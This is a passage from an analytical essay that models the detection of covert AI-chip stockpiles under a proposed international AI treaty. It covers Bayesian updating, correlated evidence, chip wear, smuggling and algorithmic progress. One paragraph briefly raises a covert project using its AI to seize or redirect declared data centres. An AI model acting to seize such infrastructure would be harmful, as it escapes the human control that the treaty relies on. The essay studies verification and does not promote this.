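*weight after t years = starting belief × e^(−detection rate × t)*

The weight of "no covert stock" stays at 0.70, since there is nothing to find. After one year the four weights are 0.70, 0.136, 0.074 and 0.018, which add up to 0.928. Dividing each weight by this sum turns them back into probabilities, so the probability of the largest project is 0.018 ÷ 0.928, or about 2%.

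| Years without a find | No covert stock | 100,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e | 2 million H100e | Expected covert stock (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 165,000 |
| 1 | 75% | 15% | 8% | 2% | 94,000 |
| 3 | 82% | 13% | 5% | 0.3% | 43,000 |
| 5 | 86% | 11% | 3% | 0.04% | 26,000 |
| 10 | 92% | 7% | 0.7% | almost 0% | 11,000 |

The expected stock falls by 43% in the first year, mostly because analysts quickly rule out the largest project. By year three, the chance that the largest project exists has fallen from 5% to 0.3%, but the chance that the smallest exists has fallen only from 15% to 13%. Further progress is slow because the projects not yet ruled out are mostly hard to find.

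The upper limit moves in steps because the model has only four possible sizes. If the search finds nothing, the limit at 95% confidence starts at 500,000 H100e, falls to 100,000 just after year three, and reaches zero after about 14 years. At 99% confidence, it starts at 2 million, falls to 500,000 in less than two years, and reaches 100,000 after about eight and a half years.

Analysts can use the chip balance to narrow their starting beliefs. In the best case from the section on tracing, auditors cannot account for 200,000 H100e, with a standard deviation of about 140,000. For each possible size of the covert stock, the analysts calculate how likely that gap would be. The gap is 1.4 standard deviations from the average expected with no covert stock, 0.7 from the average with a stock of 100,000 and 2.1 from the average with a stock of 500,000. Under the normal curve, the relative likelihoods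 are 0.36, 0.77 and 0.10, and practically zero for a stock of 2 million. Multiplying these by the starting beliefs and rescaling as before gives 67% for no covert stock, 31% for 100,000 and 3% for 500,000.

The balance immediately cuts the expected stock from 165,000 to 44,000 H100e, which would take about three years with the search alone. But it also doubles the chance of the smallest covert stock, because a gap of 200,000 fits that scenario better than any other. If the auditors had found no gap, the expected stock would have fallen to about 14,000.

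### When one deception defeats several kinds of evidence

Analysts can multiply the chances that different kinds of evidence would miss a hidden project only if those chances are independent. Suppose power data, supplier records and reports from staff would each miss an existing project 40% of the time. If they were independent, the chance that all three missed it would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. Analysts who began with a 30% belief in a project would then lower it to about 2.7% after three clean results.

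The correct calculation for two kinds of evidence is

*chance that both miss = chance that A misses × chance that B misses, given that A has missed*

The last term can be far higher than 40%. Suppose one project in five runs behind a cover story good enough to fool all three, such as a military base with its own power station, its own purchasing office and vetted staff. For each kind of evidence still to miss 40% of all projects, it must miss 25% of the other four-fifths. The chance that all three miss is then

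*0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ ≈ 21%*

The belief falls only to about 8%, three times what the analysts would get by multiplying. Seven more kinds of evidence that the cover story also defeats would hardly lower it, since the 0.2 would remain.

Huawei's purchase of dies through Sophgo is a real example of records failing together. All of TSMC's records of the order began with the same misleading customer name, so ten of them would have been little better than one. Records that one government controls can also fail together, since Beijing could order a state-owned utility to alter its power data and SMIC to alter its wafer counts at the same time.

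A related error is to count the same evidence twice. If analysts used the chip balance to set their starting beliefs, the number of chips located already reflects an audit that only confirms the declared list. If an intelligence tip led inspectors to a building, the tip and the visit are not two independent searches.

One way to add dependence to the model of size and time is to assume that one project in five is so well protected that its detection rate is a tenth of the usual rate. After five years without a find, the expected stock is then 48,000 H100e instead of 26,000. The chance of the largest project is 0.75%, about eighteen times the chance without protected projects. Protection matters most for big projects because a search at the usual detection rate would have found nearly all of them, so almost all the big projects that remain hidden are protected.

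### Wear, new leaks and better algorithms

So far, the sizes of covert stocks have been treated as fixed. Real stocks would shrink as chips failed and grow as new ones arrived, and what a given stock could do would also change.

A covert project without new supplies would lose chips over time, but measurements from newer chips suggest the losses would be slower than one reader of the scenario argued. The reader expected most chips to break after about five years of use, so that the project would fade away. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, it reported that faulty processors and errors in their memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. If every interruption had cost one chip, about 9% of them would have failed in a year. That overstates the losses, because restarting a chip sometimes fixes the fault, although failures may also become more common as chips age.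 At 9% a year, 62% of a covert stock would still work after five years and 39% after ten. A project of 500,000 H100e would have about 310,000 left after five years, so chip failures would help the other side but not end the problem.

In the same discussion, another reader listed several reasons to expect untracked compute to fall during a long shutdown. Managers and staff change, and each newcomer may object or reveal the secret. Owners may run the chips hard enough to damage them, or sell them to a government buy-back scheme. Intelligence agencies also accumulate years of work on the same targets. The model leaves out these reasons for the detection rate to rise over time.

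New leaks have the opposite effect, and they depend on how fast the world makes chips. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that the world's chip stock would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100e by December 2027. At that pace it would reach about 225 million a year later, close to the 200 million in the scenario. This growth makes any fixed covert stock a smaller share of the total.

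But if the world's stock doubled each year from 200 million, factories would make 6.2 billion H100e in five years. If 0.1% of them escaped, the leaks would add 6.2 million H100e, four times the median diversion. To keep new leaks below 1.5 million, inspectors could let no more than about 0.024% escape.

Today's controls are much less effective than that. The alleged diversions that Epoch AI counted by the end of 2025 equal a quarter of the compute it estimates China had legally imported or made itself. Its median estimate of all smuggling in 2025 is about 480,000 H100e. If the world's stock grew 2.25-fold that year, the smuggled chips were about 4% of the new compute, or about 160 times the share in the example. Smuggled chips need not become covert chips, and a deal with auditors in every factory should do far better than export officers with no access to China. Still, the example shows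 why Plan A puts joint control of new chips before the search for old ones.

Wear and leaks push a covert stock towards the level where losses equal additions. If 9% of chips fail and 100,000 H100e leak in each year, that level is about 1.1 million H100e. A stock that started at 1.5 million would fall to about 1.35 million after five years, compared with 940,000 without leaks. Each new shipment would also give investigators another chance to find the project.

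Better algorithms may matter more than either, because they let the same chips do more. In the model of size and time, the expected covert stock falls by a factor of 6.4 in the first five years. If algorithms improved by 45% a year, the expected stock would be as capable after those five years as on the first day. Over the next five years the expected stock falls only by a factor of 2.4, and an improvement of 20% a year would be enough to offset that. The calculation understates the deal's success in one respect, because the chance that any project exists has meanwhile fallen from 30% to 8%. It still shows that a search that has almost stopped reducing the estimate cannot offset better algorithms for long.

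In a debate about shutting down AI development altogether, one of Plan A's authors imagined a covert project of 100,000 chips that had made its algorithms 10 to 100 times better between 2030 and 2040, and was a few years from automating AI research. That improvement, 26% to 58% a year, is a rough guide to the likely speed of covert algorithmic progress. He argued that such a project would gain little geopolitical advantage under Plan A, where legal AI keeps advancing, but might gain one under a shutdown. He did not think the comparison was obvious either way.

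Plan A proposes that progress come mainly from more compute, because covert projects can use published algorithms but don't get the added compute. It would also have regulators steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as big libraries of training exercises or software designed for particular chips. According to a podcast host, one of the authors accepts that publishing research will not slow algorithmic progress enough on its own and that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation. A reader doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, since companies and countries willing to bend the rules would get ahead.

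Another reader argued that the median diversion was already too large to be safe. It could perform at least 1.5 million petaFLOP per second (a petaFLOP is 10^15 operations), and the reader assumed that a human brain needs about one. The covert project could then in principle run more than a million human-speed minds, if it found an algorithm as efficient as the brain. The authors replied that the plan is meant to restrain algorithms. The reader's better question was what would stop the project from working out the forbidden algorithms itself. The main obstacle would be a shortage of compute for experiments, so the answer again depends on the size of the hidden stock. Staffing would also limit the project. Few people have the know-how for frontier development, and many of them would face social pressure not to join a secret project, a point made in the discussion of MIRI's reply to critics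 who expect countries to cheat.

A covert project might also use its AI to seize or redirect declared chips. Some critics think this makes Plan A more vulnerable than a shutdown, since there would be more data centres and robots to take. If it could, the hidden stock needed to pose a danger would be smaller than a calculation based only on the hidden chips suggests.

### Whether a project can be found after the diversion

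The most important disagreement about Plan A's model is over when covert projects are detected. Moving chips off the books is risky because it involves sellers, carriers and false records. If a project that survives this stage is then safe, years of searching add nothing. In reply to the objection that the deal seemed to use up America's lead, the AI Futures Project said this would follow only if nobody could detect a covert project after it had started. In the scenario, both sides are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they have lie detectors and ways to check AI work without exposing secrets. Even without those tools, the AI Futures Project thinks somebody would very likely find a project the size of the one in the branch, though it is less sure.

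The table shows what is at stake, using the model of size and time and counting only years without a find.

| Assumption | Expected covert stock after 1 year (H100e) | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search continues at the original rates | 94,000 | 43,000 | 26,000 | 11,000 |
| Every detection rate is half as high | 123,000 | 74,000 | 50,000 | 26,000 |
| One project in five cuts its rate by 90% | 107,000 | 64,000 | 48,000 | 30,000 |
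| Detection is possible only in the first year | 94,000 | 94,000 | 94,000 | 94,000 |

If projects are vulnerable to detection only in the first year, the estimate stops at 94,000 H100e, and the chance that some covert project exists stays at about 25%. This assumption seems too pessimistic. A data centre could be detected for as long as it runs, because it needs power, cooling, repairs and staff. Syria's hidden sarin came to light through its use, more than three years after the declaration. But a cheat could store the chips until the searchers lost interest, and idle chips would be harder to detect because they need little power, cooling or staff.

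The authors' confidence about 2040 depends a good deal on lie detectors and similar new tools. With the model's original detection rates, the chance that a covert project exists would still be about 10% after eight years. If the new tools raised every detection rate to 1.0 a year from the end of year five, it would be under 1%. One author thinks such lie detectors are about two-thirds likely in a world that pauses AI at the level of top human experts. Weighting the two cases by that estimate gives roughly 4%, which is good, but not enough to make a government "very confident" if it cares about the last few per cent. The same author said that lie detectors were not particularly important to whether Plan A was a good idea. That is easier to accept if ordinary detection of large projects, which would be the fallback, works as well as the authors expect.

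Some critics are more optimistic about ordinary detection. One put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project above 70%, and expected the other side to bomb it. He gave no period, and he was describing a world that had shut its most advanced chip factories, where a secret project would be a glaring breach. In the model, the search finds 62% of covert projects within five years and 80% within ten, so the two estimates are compatible for projects of mixed sizes. They differ for small projects, such as the hidden stock of about 100,000 H100e that the critic had in mind. At a discovery rate of 0.1 a year, a project of that size takes 12 years to reach a 70% chance of discovery.

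The same critic thought neither government would try to cheat, because both would fear AI and know how likely they were to get caught. An opponent replied that each side could always gain power from an AI slightly stronger than the deal allows, so governments that feared AI would agree on a lower ceiling but still have a reason to break it. The critic answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when it isn't in their narrow interest, and the opponent accepted this as a separate reason for a deal to hold.

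The argument affects the starting beliefs more than the detection rates, and the estimate depends heavily on those beliefs. If each covert project were a third as likely, so that the analysts started with a 10% belief that any covert project existed, the expected stock would begin at 55,000 H100e and fall to about 7,000 after five years. Doubling every detection rate instead would bring the original estimate down to 11,000 in the same time.

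The modellers say they remain substantially uncertain, and members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing. They think more work could improve the analysis considerably, and they have considered offering prizes for useful follow-up research on the plan.
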